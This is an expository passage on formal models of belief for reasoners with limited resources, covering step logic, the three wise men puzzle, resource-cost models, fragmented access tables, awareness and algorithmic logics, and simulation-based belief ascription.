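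Step logic also lets agents reason about their own beliefs and the time. Now(i) means that the time is i, and K(i, φ) means that the agent believed φ at time i. An agent cannot list everything it does not believe at this moment, because the list would be infinite and each entry would be a new belief. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis therefore let it discover only what it did not believe one time step ago. They apply this to an example from the computer scientist Robert Moore, in which someone reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it." At time i the agent has no belief that it has a brother. At time i + 1 it notices this, and at time i + 2 it concludes that it has no brother.

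Because beliefs need not carry over, an agent in step logic can also change its mind. In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues describe one version in which each derived belief has a record of the beliefs that led to it. When the agent finds that it believes both φ and not-φ, it stops trusting both, along with everything in their records. Suppose Ann has concluded that the bus will be late and then sees it arrive on time. Within two time steps, these rules would make her drop r, not-r, q and all three premises. This result is definite, whereas the possible-worlds model doesn't specify which premise she would give up. But it is hardly realistic, since most people would go on believing that the bus had just arrived.

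### The three wise men

Dates are essential when one agent draws conclusions from another's silence. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, introduced the field to a puzzle about three wise men, which Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues tell as follows.

A king tests his three advisers by seating them in a line, all facing the same way, so that the back man sees the other two, the middle man sees only the front man, and the front man sees nobody. He places a black or white card behind each man, where only those sitting further back can see it, and tells them that at least one card is white. Each man must announce the colour of his own card as soon as he knows it, and the first to do so correctly will win a reward. For several minutes nobody speaks. Then the front man says, "My card is white."

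The front man has seen no cards and reasons entirely from the others' silence. If his card and the middle man's were both black, the back man would have seen two black cards and announced at once that his own was white. He said nothing, so at least one of the two front cards is white. The middle man can also work this out. If he saw a black card in front of him, he would know that his own was white and would say so. He has said nothing either, so the front man's card must be white.

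This argument assumes that the men do not lie, have the same reasoning abilities and think at the same speed. Elgot-Drapkin (1991), in *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem*, complains that earlier formal treatments ignored the time the reasoning takes. In step logic, the front man starts with sixteen premises, fourteen of which concern what the other men know, how they reason, what they hear or when they speak. Two of these are that the middle man takes one time step to apply modus ponens and that the back man would announce his colour one time step after working it out.

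These premises fix when each announcement would have come. If the back man saw two black cards at time 1, he would know his own colour at time 2 and speak at time 3. If the middle man saw a black card, he would know his own colour at time 9 and speak at time 10. The front man's derivation then runs as follows:

| Time | What the front man works out |
|---|---|
| 5 | At time 4 he knew of no announcement by the back man at time 3. |
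| 6 | So the back man made none at time 3. |
| 7 | The middle man knew this at time 4. |
| 8 | At time 5 the middle man knew that the back man had not known his own colour at time 2. |
| 9 | At time 6 the middle man knew that the back man had not seen two black cards. |
| 10 | At time 7 the middle man knew that the two front cards were not both black. |
| 11 | At time 8 the middle man knew that if the front card was black, his own was white. |
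| 12 | If the middle man knew at time 8 that the front card was black, he knew at time 9 that his own was white. Also, at time 11 the front man knew of no announcement by the middle man at time 10. |
| 13 | So the middle man made none at time 10. |
| 14 | So the middle man did not know at time 9 that his own card was white. |
| 15 | So he did not know at time 8 that the front card was black. |
| 16 | He can see the front card, so it is not black. |
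| 17 | So it is white. |

From time 7 to time 12, the front man reconstructs what the middle man was thinking three time steps earlier. To do this, he also has to represent what the middle man thought about the back man.

Now suppose the front card is black, the middle card is white, and the middle man reasons more slowly than the front man assumes, so the middle man will not be ready to speak until time 20. At time 10 the front man hears nothing, just as he would if his own card were white. He goes through the same derivation and wrongly announces at time 17 that his card is white. Each of his inferences is valid, but he relies on a false premise about how quickly the middle man reasons.

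If the back man is slow, his silence can mislead the middle man instead. Suppose the two front cards are black and the back man is still thinking at time 3. The middle man infers from the silence that at least one of those cards is white. He sees that the front man's card is black, so at time 10 he wrongly announces that his own is white.

A reasoner who wants to learn from silence therefore needs to know the latest time by which the other person would have spoken. Setting this time too late only prolongs the wait, but setting it too early can lead to a false conclusion. Many versions of the puzzle avoid this problem by having the king ask everyone at once, in several rounds, as in the related muddy children puzzle. Speed then doesn't matter, as long as everyone finishes thinking before the next round.

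Ordinary conversation has no rounds. If Ann says nothing about being late, a friend may conclude that she hasn't heard about the bridge. That conclusion is reasonable only if Ann has had time to think about the bus and would have mentioned being late.

Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues also admit that one premise may give the middle man too much knowledge, because he should be able to deduce some of it himself. The premise is that he already knows that if the two front cards are not both black and the front one is black, then his own is white. Any result that the modeller supplies in this way takes the target no time to derive, so the accuracy of the dates depends on the modeller's judgement of which steps the target has to take.

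### Giving each inference a cost

Both approaches so far treat all inferences as equally hard. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, also objects to the number n in Bjerring and Skipper's model, because it is unclear what evidence could determine its value or why n steps should be manageable when n + 1 are not. In Solaki's alternative, developed partly with the logician Sonja Smets, each inference uses up some of the agent's cognitive capacity, and reasoning stops when too little remains for the next one.

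The cost of an inference is a list of numbers, one for each resource, such as time and memory. The agent's capacity is a list of the same kind. Writing ρ for a particular inference, ⟨ρ⟩φ means that the agent can carry out ρ and that φ is the case afterwards. It is true if three conditions hold:

- ρ is available to the agent, meaning that the agent recognises it as a good inference.
- The agent's capacity is at least as great as the cost of ρ for every resource.
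- φ is true after the modeller adds the conclusion of ρ to each accessible impossible world that contains its premises, and subtracts the cost of ρ from the agent's capacity.

Solaki also excludes any world that contains both a sentence and its negation. If adding a conclusion to a world would produce such a pair, the modeller removes that world from the accessible ones. The agent can therefore learn by inference that something they had thought possible is not. The model is for knowledge, but a version for belief works in much the same way.

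### What experiments show about the costs

Psychological evidence suggests that some inferences take more effort than others. Solaki reports results from Marcus and Rips (1979), who asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. For modus ponens, people said the conclusion followed in 98% of responses, and these took about 1.9 seconds. For modus tollens, they said so in only 52% of responses, and these took about 2.9 seconds.

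Psychologists disagree about why modus tollens is harder than modus ponens. Lance Rips's theory is that people have mental rules of inference, which include modus ponens but not modus tollens. To get from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p", they have to suppose p, use modus ponens to infer q, notice the contradiction and reject p. Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues hold that people picture situations. People who hear "if p then q" first picture a case where both are true. If they then learn p, they can see that q is true in this picture. If they learn "not q" instead, they have to discard the picture and think of the other cases that the conditional allows, until they find that only the case with neither p nor q is left. Modus ponens therefore requires one mental model, while modus tollens requires three. Either theory would justify treating modus tollens as requiring more effort, and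 Solaki's model does not depend on which is correct.

Whether people draw an inference correctly depends on its content as well as its form. In Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7. They must say which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A, which requires modus ponens, and 7, which requires modus tollens. In early versions, fewer than 10% of people got it right. People did much better when the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, although it has the same logical form.

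Solaki's model can accommodate this because it specifies the cognitive resources needed for particular inferences, not for general rules. Modus tollens can require fewer resources when applied to drinking ages than to vowels. But the modeller must then estimate the resources for a great many inferences, and an experiment on one topic may be of little help with another.

Solaki's own example is a simpler card problem. Alice knows that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The first card shows A and the second shows 7. Solaki gives her 5 units of time and 4 of memory, and assigns these costs:

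| | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's capacity at the start | 5 | 4 |
| Cost of modus ponens on the first card | 1 | 2 |
| Capacity left | 4 | 2 |
| Cost of modus tollens on the second card | 3 | 2 |
| Capacity left | 1 | 0 |

After the first inference, Alice knows that the first card has an even number on the back. After the second, she knows that the second card does not have a vowel on the back. At the start, her accessible worlds included an impossible world where the second card did have a vowel on the back, which she has eliminated by modus tollens. She still has one unit of time, but she can't make another inference that uses memory.

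The numbers are illustrative. Solaki bases the four units of memory on research into the limits of working memory, and each inference uses two of them because it has two premises. The times assigned to the inferences reflect only the finding that modus tollens is slower. Marcus and Rips's results do not support a ratio of three to one, since their response times presumably include reading the problem and giving an answer.

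With the same numbers, this model gives different results from counting steps. Suppose Ben believes that a closed bridge means the long route and that the long route makes the bus late. He hasn't heard about the bridge, but he sees the bus arrive on time. Using modus tollens twice, he could infer first that the bus did not take the long route, and then that the bridge is open. Ann also needs two steps to reach r, so if both rules are in the set, Bjerring and Skipper's model treats her and Ben alike. With Alice's capacity and costs, Ann's two uses of modus ponens leave her with 3 units of time and no memory. Ben's first use of modus tollens leaves him with 2 units of time, but the second needs 3. He therefore concludes that the bus did not take the long route, but not that the bridge is open.

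The order of inferences can matter too. If Alice had only 3 units of time, she could make either of her inferences but not both, so a modeller would need to know which card she considered first.

*A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Solaki) also allows the agent to learn and forget rules. If Alice says nothing about the second card, there are then two possible explanations. She may recognise modus tollens but be too tired or rushed to use it, or she may not have the rule at all. More time would help her in the first case, but in the second someone would have to teach her the rule. The 52% figure doesn't show which explanation is more common. Modus tollens could be hard for everyone, or about half of people could use it reliably while the rest cannot.

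The model fits real people less well in its treatment of memory, because Alice never gets back the memory she has used. Time does run out this way, but a person who has finished with two premises can usually stop thinking about them and make room for others. The model is more convincing if the numbers stand for general fatigue.

The other problem is that new information can make people withdraw a conclusion. In experiments Solaki describes, people learn that a woman has an essay to write, and that if she has an essay to write, she will study late in the library. They readily infer that she will study late. Many no longer do when the experimenter adds that she will study late if the library stays open, presumably because this reminds them that the library might close. In Solaki's model, as in Bjerring and Skipper's, an extra premise of this kind never blocks an inference. Step logic can represent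 the change of mind if the modeller treats the first conditional as a default, a rule to follow unless there is evidence against it.

### What the modeller has to know

Applied to Ann, the three models require different information and give different answers:

| Model | What the modeller has to supply | Answer about r |
|---|---|---|
| Bjerring and Skipper | Ann's accessible worlds, her rules and a number of steps | She can reach r in two steps. |
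| Step logic | Her starting beliefs, her rules, what she observes and when, and which beliefs she keeps | She will believe r at time 3. |
| Solaki | Her accessible worlds, the inferences available to her, their costs and her capacity | She can afford to reach r, with a certain amount of capacity left. |

H. N. Duc's logic, which Rasmussen discusses, demands even less of the modeller. It includes an operator for what the agent can eventually work out, with no limit on effort. To use it, the modeller needs to know almost nothing about Ann's abilities, but it treats the fact that the bus is late and the most obscure theorem of logic alike, as things she could eventually work out.

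The modeller may be able to read all the necessary details from a computer program's specification, but has to estimate most of them for a person. To apply step logic's predictions to the real world, the modeller also needs to know how many seconds a time step lasts. Otherwise, the modeller knows that Ann will believe r at time 3 but not whether that will be before the bus leaves.

When the estimates are uncertain, which way it is safer to err depends on what the modeller plans to do. Someone who relies on Ann working out that the bus will be late should assume that she is slower and knows fewer rules than she probably does. The front man should be equally cautious about the middle man, because the front man's conclusion depends on the middle man having had enough time. But a chess player who sets a trap relies on the opponent missing it, so the player should assume that the opponent can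 see further ahead than seems likely.

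## Can belief be defined by what a person can retrieve or compute?

On the step-by-step models, Ann does not believe that the bus will be late until she has worked it out, even if she would say so the moment anyone asked. Another approach counts a sentence among Ann's beliefs if she could retrieve or compute the answer when asked about it. This tells the modeller something new only if it comes with an account of how Ann searches her memory and computes, because otherwise it just lists the answers that the modeller was trying to predict.

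### Information that is stored but out of reach

Stalnaker, who defended possible worlds by dividing the mind into compartments, held that people can have information available for some purposes and not for others. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, give the example of a reverse phone book, which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. It had the same entries as an ordinary phone book, sorted by number instead of by name. A hacker with only a number could find the name at once, but would have had to read hundreds of pages to find it in the ordinary book.

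Human memory has the same feature. Jack rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans and cannot say. A modeller who ascribes to Jack the belief that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H will expect him to answer both questions, and a modeller who denies it will expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo use an access table instead, which pairs each situation with the information Jack can use in it:

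| Situation | Information available to Jack |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and must give the apartment | Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H |
| He hears an apartment number and must give the name | Nothing relevant |

Access can also change without any new information. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people who get stuck already know the word "dreamt" and can spell it. When they find the answer, information they had all along becomes available for a new purpose.

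### Beliefs that never meet

A divided mind can hold two beliefs without combining them. Suppose Ann heard about the bridge on the radio this morning, and knows about the bus route from years of taking it. The modeller can represent her by two sets of possible worlds, called fragments:

- Fragment 1 contains the four worlds where p is true (the bridge is closed).
- Fragment 2 contains the four worlds where p → q and q → r are both true (a closed bridge means the long route, and the long route makes the bus late).

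The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern developed this idea in the 1980s as a logic of local reasoning. In their logic, an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true at every world in at least one fragment, and implicitly believes it if it is true at every world that all the fragments share. Ann therefore explicitly believes all three premises. She does not explicitly believe r, because each fragment contains a world where the bus is on time. The only world in both fragments is the one where p, q and r are all true, so she implicitly believes r.

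Fragments can also conflict. Someone may think a meeting is on Tuesday when planning the week and on the 14th when filling in a form, although the 14th is a Wednesday. Each fragment is consistent, so the conflict does not imply that the person believes every sentence.

Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a person believes something if at least one of their fragments supports it, because the rule leaves out which fragment guides which action. They imagine a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. A second witness does the reverse. Under the rule, both witnesses believe that the culprit had a beard and also that he had none, so only an access table distinguishes them. Elga and Rayo would ascribe an ordinary belief to a divided person only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with that belief.

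The modeller has to decide how finely to divide the situations. Rows that are too broad miss differences like Jack's, but if every question has its own row, the table only catalogues behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo recommend a balance between the two, without requiring the rows to match parts of the brain. Schwarz is less sure that such a balance always exists. What someone can retrieve may depend on low-level facts about their memory that have no simple description in terms of information and purposes.

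### Each fragment is still omniscient

The main weakness of this approach is that, although dividing the mind prevents inferences between fragments, inferences within a fragment are automatic. In Fragment 2, p → r is true at every world, so Ann believes that if the bridge is closed the bus will be late, even if she has never put the two conditionals together. If the fragment contained two thousand linked conditionals, she would believe the conditional linking the first sentence to the last. She would also believe every tautology.

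Stalnaker explained ignorance of tautologies as ignorance about language. He held that there is only one necessary proposition, the one true at all possible worlds, and that everybody believes it. A logic student may still not know that a particular string of symbols expresses it, since that is a contingent fact about language. But the student does know that the axioms express truths and that modus ponens leads from true sentences to true sentences. These facts imply that every theorem expresses a truth, so on this view the student should know that too. Stalnaker replied that the student's knowledge may be scattered across fragments.

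Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, accept both parts of this defence for the sake of argument and find that it still fails. Suppose someone knows, within a single fragment, that certain premises are true and that certain rules preserve truth. The person then knows every conclusion that the rules can reach from those premises, by the same step-by-step argument as in the collapse result. Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience. The defence needs the axioms and rules to be in different fragments, but a student can write them all on one page and still have no view on a theorem that takes many steps to prove. Giving every axiom a separate fragment would avoid the result, but the fragments would then add little to a list of sentences.

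Elga and Rayo (2021) give a more developed version in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. In their example, Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a logic problem within seconds, and the answer is on a note nearby. Looking at the note is plainly reasonable, but standard decision theory implies that it is wasted effort. The theory represents Watson by one probability function that gives every logical truth probability 1, so he is already certain of the answer. Elga and Rayo instead give each row of his access table its own coherent probability function, and he acts on the one for his current situation. His competence then depends on the whole table, because each new row makes another batch of obvious logical information available as his attention moves.

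In Ann's case, one row could make q available when she thinks about the route, and another could make r available when she then thinks about the time. This avoids the collapse result because the easy steps lie between rows. But each row is still closed under logical consequence, which is why Bjerring and Tang think their objection applies here too. If Ann has all her premises in mind at once, in a row that also includes the rule, that row makes r available, and even consequences two thousand steps away.

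### Awareness, deduction and algorithms

Other definitions limit what the target believes by restricting sentences or computations. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare several of them.

Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic keeps the possible worlds and adds a set of sentences that the agent is aware of:

> An agent believes φ if and only if φ is true at every accessible world and φ is in the agent's awareness set.

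Ann has one accessible world, where p, q and r are all true. If her awareness set contains only her three premises, she believes only those. When someone asks about the bus, the modeller can add r to the set, and she believes it immediately. But she would come to believe a very distant consequence just as easily, since she only needs to become aware of it.

Economists usually define awareness by subject matter. The agent is unaware of certain atomic sentences and of every sentence that contains one of them, but aware of everything else. This definition suits someone who has never thought of a possible outcome of a war, or never met the word "dodecahedron", but it cannot represent Ann's failure to believe r. She is aware of q → r, so under this definition she is also aware of r. Since r is true at her only accessible world, she counts as believing it.

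Konolige's deduction model represents the target's beliefs with a set of base beliefs and a set of inference rules, which may be incomplete, instead of accessible worlds. The target believes everything that the rules can derive from the base. If Ann's only rule is modus ponens, she can derive q and r from her base of three premises, but if her only rule is modus tollens, she can derive nothing new. The model can represent someone who lacks a rule, but not someone who has the rule and runs out of time to apply it.

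In an algorithmic model, the target has a procedure that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The target believes the sentence if and only if the procedure returns "Yes". Halpern and Pucella call a procedure sound if every sentence that gets "Yes" is true at all accessible worlds and every sentence that gets "No" is false at one or more of them. A sound procedure may return "?" for any sentence.

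Ann's procedure might check whether the sentence is among her premises, then apply modus ponens up to twice, and return "?" if neither step gives an answer. It returns "Yes" for r. The text file on the bus company's server contains the same premises, but its procedure only searches for matching text, so it returns "?" for r. Ann and the file can therefore store the same premises and have different beliefs.

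A longer chain separates the definitions. Suppose Ann also has p₁ and two thousand conditionals from p₁ → p₂ to p₂₀₀₀ → p₂₀₀₁.

| Definition | Does Ann believe r? | Does she believe p₂₀₀₁? |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness by subject matter | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness sentence by sentence | If the modeller lists it | If the modeller lists it |
| Deduction with modus ponens | Yes | Yes |
| Deduction with modus tollens only | No | No |
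| Algorithm with two uses of modus ponens | Yes | No |

Only the algorithm gives a reason for treating the two conclusions differently. But the modeller has to supply the limit of two uses and needs evidence for it.

### An adversary who cannot factor

Computer security depends on the difference between what information implies and what someone can compute from it. Some encryption systems use a large public number n that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. The factors of n are the same in every possible world, so under Hintikka's rule an adversary who knows n also knows its factors and can read the messages.

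An algorithmic model can give the adversary a realistic procedure, such as dividing n by each number up to a trillion. This procedure quickly finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but it returns "?" for the product of two primes with three hundred digits each.

Whether the adversary counts as knowing the factors of n can depend on how the query is worded. If someone asks whether n equals a × b, with the correct primes filled in, the adversary only has to multiply. A sensible procedure will return "Yes", and the adversary will count as knowing the factors. But nobody supplies the primes during a real attack. Like Jack, the adversary may be able to confirm an answer without being able to produce it, so the modeller should ask whether the adversary can obtain the key or the message.

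Halpern and Pucella use a query of this kind with Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard description of adversaries. A Dolev–Yao adversary can split a joined message into its parts and decrypt a message if it has the right key, but cannot break a code. Suppose the adversary intercepts two joined items: a key k₂ encrypted with k₁, and a message m encrypted with k₂. If it has k₁, it can split the items, decrypt k₂ and then decrypt m. Without k₁, it can only split the items. To determine whether the adversary has m, the procedure searches for a derivation of m from these steps and returns "Yes" if it finds one. This adversary also fits Konolige's model because it works by inference rules.

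### Why all these approaches can fit any beliefs

These definitions have less in common than a theorem proved by Heinrich Wansing and others in the 1990s might suggest. The theorem, which Halpern and Pucella review, covers awareness, algorithms, impossible worlds and the syntactic approach, in which the modeller lists the sentences that the target believes at each world. It states that for any finite set of sentences F and any set of sentences G that is consistent in propositional logic, each approach has a model containing a world where every sentence in G is true and the target believes exactly the sentences in F.

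The proof needs only one possible world, w. Since G is consistent, the modeller can assign truth values at w that make all of G true. The rest depends on the approach:

- In the syntactic approach, the list at w is F.
- In awareness logic, no worlds are accessible and the awareness set is F. Every sentence is true at all accessible worlds, because there are none, so awareness alone decides what the target believes.
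- In the algorithmic approach, the procedure returns "Yes" for the members of F and for nothing else.
- In the impossible-worlds approach, the only accessible world is an impossible one whose list is F.

For Ann, F contains her three premises and G contains p, q and r. But the construction works equally well if F contains only r, or "it is snowing and it is cold" without "it is snowing". These models therefore support no general laws of belief beyond those of propositional logic. If a modeller learns that Ann believes p and p → q, she may or may not believe q, or even "p and p", according to the theory. No set of answers could count against it. The modeller can make predictions only by adding constraints, such as a particular procedure for Ann or a rule that she believes both halves of any conjunction she believes.

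Local reasoning cannot be on the list because each fragment is closed under logical consequence. Someone who believes "it is snowing and it is cold" must also believe that it is snowing. The approach therefore makes some predictions before the modeller adds anything, although the objection from local omniscience is that many of them are wrong.

The four approaches also stop being equivalent if at least one world, whether possible or impossible, must be accessible. Awareness logic has only possible worlds, so everything the target believes must then be true together at one of them, and the logic can no longer represent the person with two dates for one meeting. An impossible-worlds model still can, because its accessible worlds can all be impossible. The requirement matters when the modeller assigns probabilities to worlds, since there must be some worlds to assign them to.

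### How to choose an approach

Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing a model based on why the target falls short of omniscience. If the target has never thought of certain possibilities, a model of awareness based on subject matter works well and is no harder to apply than the standard model.

If the target lacks computing power, an algorithmic model is best when the modeller knows the algorithm or can narrow it down to a few candidates, but modellers often don't know this much. For example, Alice may wonder whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message, without knowing or caring how Eve would do it. Halpern and Pucella suggest an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message's content at some worlds and not at others. Alice can then consider how likely each case is.

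Impossible worlds are useful for modelling an agent who misunderstands which situations are possible. Suppose Alice does not know whether a large number is prime. The model needs a world for each answer, as it does for the person in Jago's example who was unsure about a theorem. An awareness model could instead have only one world, in which the number is prime, and leave that fact out of Alice's awareness set. This correctly implies that she cannot tell whether the number is prime, but does not represent that she thinks it might not be.

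The modeller still has to decide which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella propose starting from the target's own rough description of the situation. If Alice cares about three numbers, she can imagine any combination of them being prime, which gives eight worlds, seven of them impossible. A simple test then removes the worlds she would easily recognise as impossible. The test might detect that 3 is prime but not that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. As Alice thinks harder, the modeller can use a stronger test to remove more worlds.

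Ann understands every sentence involved and is not mistaken about the bus route. Her limits are computational, so an algorithmic model suits her if the modeller can find out roughly how she reasons.

### Whether the proofs are short enough

Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, object that awareness sets, lists and algorithms act as filters, admitting some sentences and excluding others without explaining why. They compare chess with noughts and crosses. The rules of each game determine how to play without losing. An adult can learn a safe strategy for noughts and crosses and the proof that it is safe, but the proof for chess is far too long to learn. A filter can admit the first strategy and exclude the second, but it does not give proof length as the reason.

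Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for the modeller's theory, which asks whether an agent could feasibly prove what the theory counts as known:

> Whenever the theory proves "the agent knows F", F has a proof whose size is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the sentence "the agent knows F".

Computer scientists commonly treat polynomial growth, such as the square or cube of the input's size, as feasible. A stronger test requires an algorithm that constructs the proof from the knowledge claim in polynomial time.

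Standard epistemic logic forms "the agent knows F" by adding a single symbol to F, and it proves this statement for every tautology F. It would pass the weaker test only if every tautology had a proof of polynomial size. Artemov and Kuznets show that this is impossible unless NP = co-NP, which is equivalent to some proof system having such short proofs for all tautologies. Passing the stronger test would require P = NP. Duc's operator for what an agent can eventually work out has the same defect, because it does not indicate how much work is involved.

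The remedy is to include the number of steps an agent needs in the claim about what it knows. In one of Artemov and Kuznets's systems, an agent knows each axiom in one step. If the agent can learn φ → ψ in n steps and φ in m steps, learning ψ takes n + m + 1. Their test does not yet cover reasoning from assumptions, so to apply it to Ann, we treat her premises as axioms. She then knows q in 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 steps and r in 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, which matches the five lines of the proof: p, p → q, q, q → r, r. By the same count, p₂₀₀₁ takes 4,001 steps. Artemov and Kuznets add the number of steps to the size of the claim, so a claim about a conclusion that takes many steps is itself large. The system passes the weaker test if proof size is measured in lines.

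To pass the stronger test, the claim must also record how the proof goes. Justification logic does this by attaching a label to each thing known. If a, b and c label Ann's premises p, p → q and q → r, then b·a labels q and c·(b·a) labels r. A reader can reconstruct her reasoning from the second label, because it shows b applied to a and then c applied to the result.

The test helps a modeller reject theories that credit agents with knowledge they have done nothing to acquire. It does not settle whether Ann will find the proof, because a short proof can be hard to find. She may also not need a long proof if she remembers the conclusion or heard it from someone she trusts. In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Soysal (2024) makes this objection to any account that measures triviality by derivation length.

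### Believing what one can quickly compute

Soysal's own measure is time. The target has an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and believes a sentence if the algorithm returns "Yes" within a threshold of perhaps a few seconds. The threshold can vary with the context. Ola has never thought about 19,822 + 2, but she can say at once that it is 19,824, so she already believes that it is. She also knows that her school has 6,299 students, but she could not quickly work out whether that number is prime, so she has no belief either way.

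To keep Hintikka's rule, Soysal defines the accessible worlds by the algorithm. A world is accessible if every sentence with a quick "Yes" is true there and no sentence with a quick "No" is. Any set of sentences can be the list for an impossible world. Belief then matches the algorithm in both directions:

1. If φ gets a quick "Yes", it is true at every accessible world by definition, so the target believes it.
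2. If φ does not get a quick "Yes", consider the impossible world whose list contains exactly the sentences that do. This world is accessible and φ is not true there, so the target does not believe φ.

On its own, this model is as permissive as the others, so Soysal suggests constraints for a logically competent target. For example, if the algorithm would eventually return "Yes" for φ and for ψ, it would eventually return "Yes" for "φ and ψ", though perhaps not before the threshold. Suppose the threshold is four seconds, and Ann needs three seconds for φ, three for ψ and seven for "φ and ψ". She believes φ and believes ψ, but does not yet believe their conjunction. The constraint avoids the collapse result because the delays add up.

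Another constraint is that the algorithm returns "No" for φ whenever it would return "Yes" for not-φ. This creates a problem that Soysal does not discuss. Suppose Ann trusts the bus company's promise that the bus will be on time (not-r) and has not noticed that her other beliefs imply r. If competence also includes modus ponens, her algorithm must eventually return "Yes" for r because of those other beliefs, and "No" for r because she believes the promise. It cannot do both, so Ann does not count as competent. More generally, the constraints imply that nobody with inconsistent beliefs is competent, however hard the inconsistency is to notice. A modeller who wants to allow for ordinary confusion has to relax one of the constraints.

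Soysal also disagrees with Bjerring and Skipper about what Ann believes before anyone asks. They hold that the question may prompt her to infer r. Soysal replies that people can answer such questions immediately because they already have the belief, just as someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want a beer. On this view, belief is a disposition to act, and answering questions is only one way of acting on it. An outfielder may know where a ball will land for the purpose of catching it but be unable to describe the spot.

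What a person can retrieve depends on the situation. Ann may say "yes" within a second when someone asks whether the bus will be late, and still not leave home early, because nothing has made her think about the bus. A model that counts this as something she believes predicts her answer but gets her departure wrong, while a model that doesn't count it predicts her departure but gets her answer wrong. An access table can represent both by listing the information as available when someone asks about the bus and unavailable while she is getting ready to go out. To fill in the entry for getting ready, the modeller has to know what Ann thinks about in the morning as well as how fast she reasons.

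## When does one limited reasoner ascribe the right beliefs to another?

A limited reasoner can ascribe the right beliefs to another if it knows what the other started from, which inferences it draws and what it keeps in memory. Leaving out memory can make the ascription permanently wrong, because two people with the same premises and rules may forget different things. The logics in the previous sections mostly describe Ann from outside, as if the modeller had unlimited time to apply them. A real modeller is also limited, so it needs a method that takes a manageable amount of work.

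### Revising downwards or building upwards

The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating the target as a rational agent. The modeller works out which beliefs and desires the target ought to have in its situation, and predicts that it will act on them. Nobody is perfectly rational, so Dennett advises starting with the assumptions that people believe everything their beliefs imply and never contradict themselves, then weakening these assumptions as circumstances require.

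For Ann, this means starting with every consequence of her three premises and removing those she is unlikely to have reached. There are infinitely many consequences, so the modeller needs a rule for choosing which to remove. Jago argues in *Belief and bounded rationality* (2006) that this downward revision is hard to carry out and that several proposed methods fail.

A modeller could set a limit on difficulty and leave out every consequence above it. But a mathematician who has spent months on a theorem believes results in that area with very long proofs, yet may miss a consequence three steps from what she knows in another area. With a single limit, the modeller must either credit her with beliefs she lacks in other subjects or deny that she believes her own theorem. Separate limits for each subject would not solve the problem, since she may prove a hard theorem and then overlook an easy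 corollary.

It is also unclear how to measure difficulty. Suppose the modeller measures it by counting the steps between a belief and the evidence for it. Ann believes p (the bridge is closed), q (the bus takes the long route) and p → q. She may have learned p and p → q and inferred q. Or she may have seen the bus on the long route and inferred p → q from q, because a logician's conditional is true whenever its second part is. Her beliefs are the same either way, so the modeller can't tell from a list of them whether q is one step from the evidence or is itself evidence.

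The modeller could instead keep only the sentences that Ann is aware of, as in awareness logic. But any principle that picks out the right sentences could define her beliefs directly, without first modelling her as perfectly rational.

The alternative is to start with beliefs the target is known to have and build upwards. Jago, in *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, does this for computer programs that store facts and apply "if … then" rules to them. Each state of the model lists the program's current beliefs, and each cycle adds the conclusion of one rule. In Jago's example, a shop's program has two rules:

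- Anyone who has spent more than 1,000 is a premium customer.
- Premium customers get 10% off any product.

The program starts with the beliefs that Jones has spent more than 1,000, and that an iBook and a pair of sunglasses are products. In the first cycle it can conclude only that Jones is a premium customer. In the second it adds a discount on either the iBook or the sunglasses, and in the third it adds the other. After two cycles the program can believe that the iBook is discounted, and after three it must. The modeller never has to remove a belief, because the model includes only what the program has derived.

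Jago also proves that if two copies of one of these programs start with the same beliefs and apply their rules in different orders for the same number of cycles, they can always go on to reach the same beliefs. A modeller who doesn't know the order will therefore eventually be right about what the program believes. But the proof assumes that the program never forgets anything.

### Using one's own reasoning as a model

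To build upwards, the modeller must know the target's rules. One shortcut is simulation, in which the modeller applies its own reasoning to the target's premises and ascribes the result to the target. If Mary sees dark clouds and hears thunder, someone who would expect rain in her place can conclude that she expects rain.

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, set out conditions under which this works. They represent each agent's beliefs by a belief machine with two functions:

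- TELL(S, φ) is the state that the machine enters if it is in state S and receives the sentence φ.
- ASK(S, φ) is the machine's answer, yes or no, to the query φ in state S.

An agent believes φ if and only if its machine answers yes to φ. The machine must always answer in finite time, and it covers only the inferences the agent makes without conscious effort. Most people would say they already knew whether 12 is prime but had to work out whether 97 is. An agent who works something out can enter the result into the machine, which changes what the agent believes.

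To simulate a target who believes φ₁, …, φₙ, the modeller takes a machine in its initial state, enters those sentences and asks about ψ. If the answer is yes, the modeller concludes that the target believes ψ. Kaplan and Schubert assume that everyone has the same machine, so that people differ only in what they have learned. They prove that simulation never ascribes a false belief if the machine also meets three conditions:

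- **Closure:** entering a sentence that the machine already believes does not change what it believes.
- **Finite basis:** whatever the machine believes, a new machine could come to believe exactly the same by receiving some finite list of sentences, accepting each one and giving up nothing along the way.
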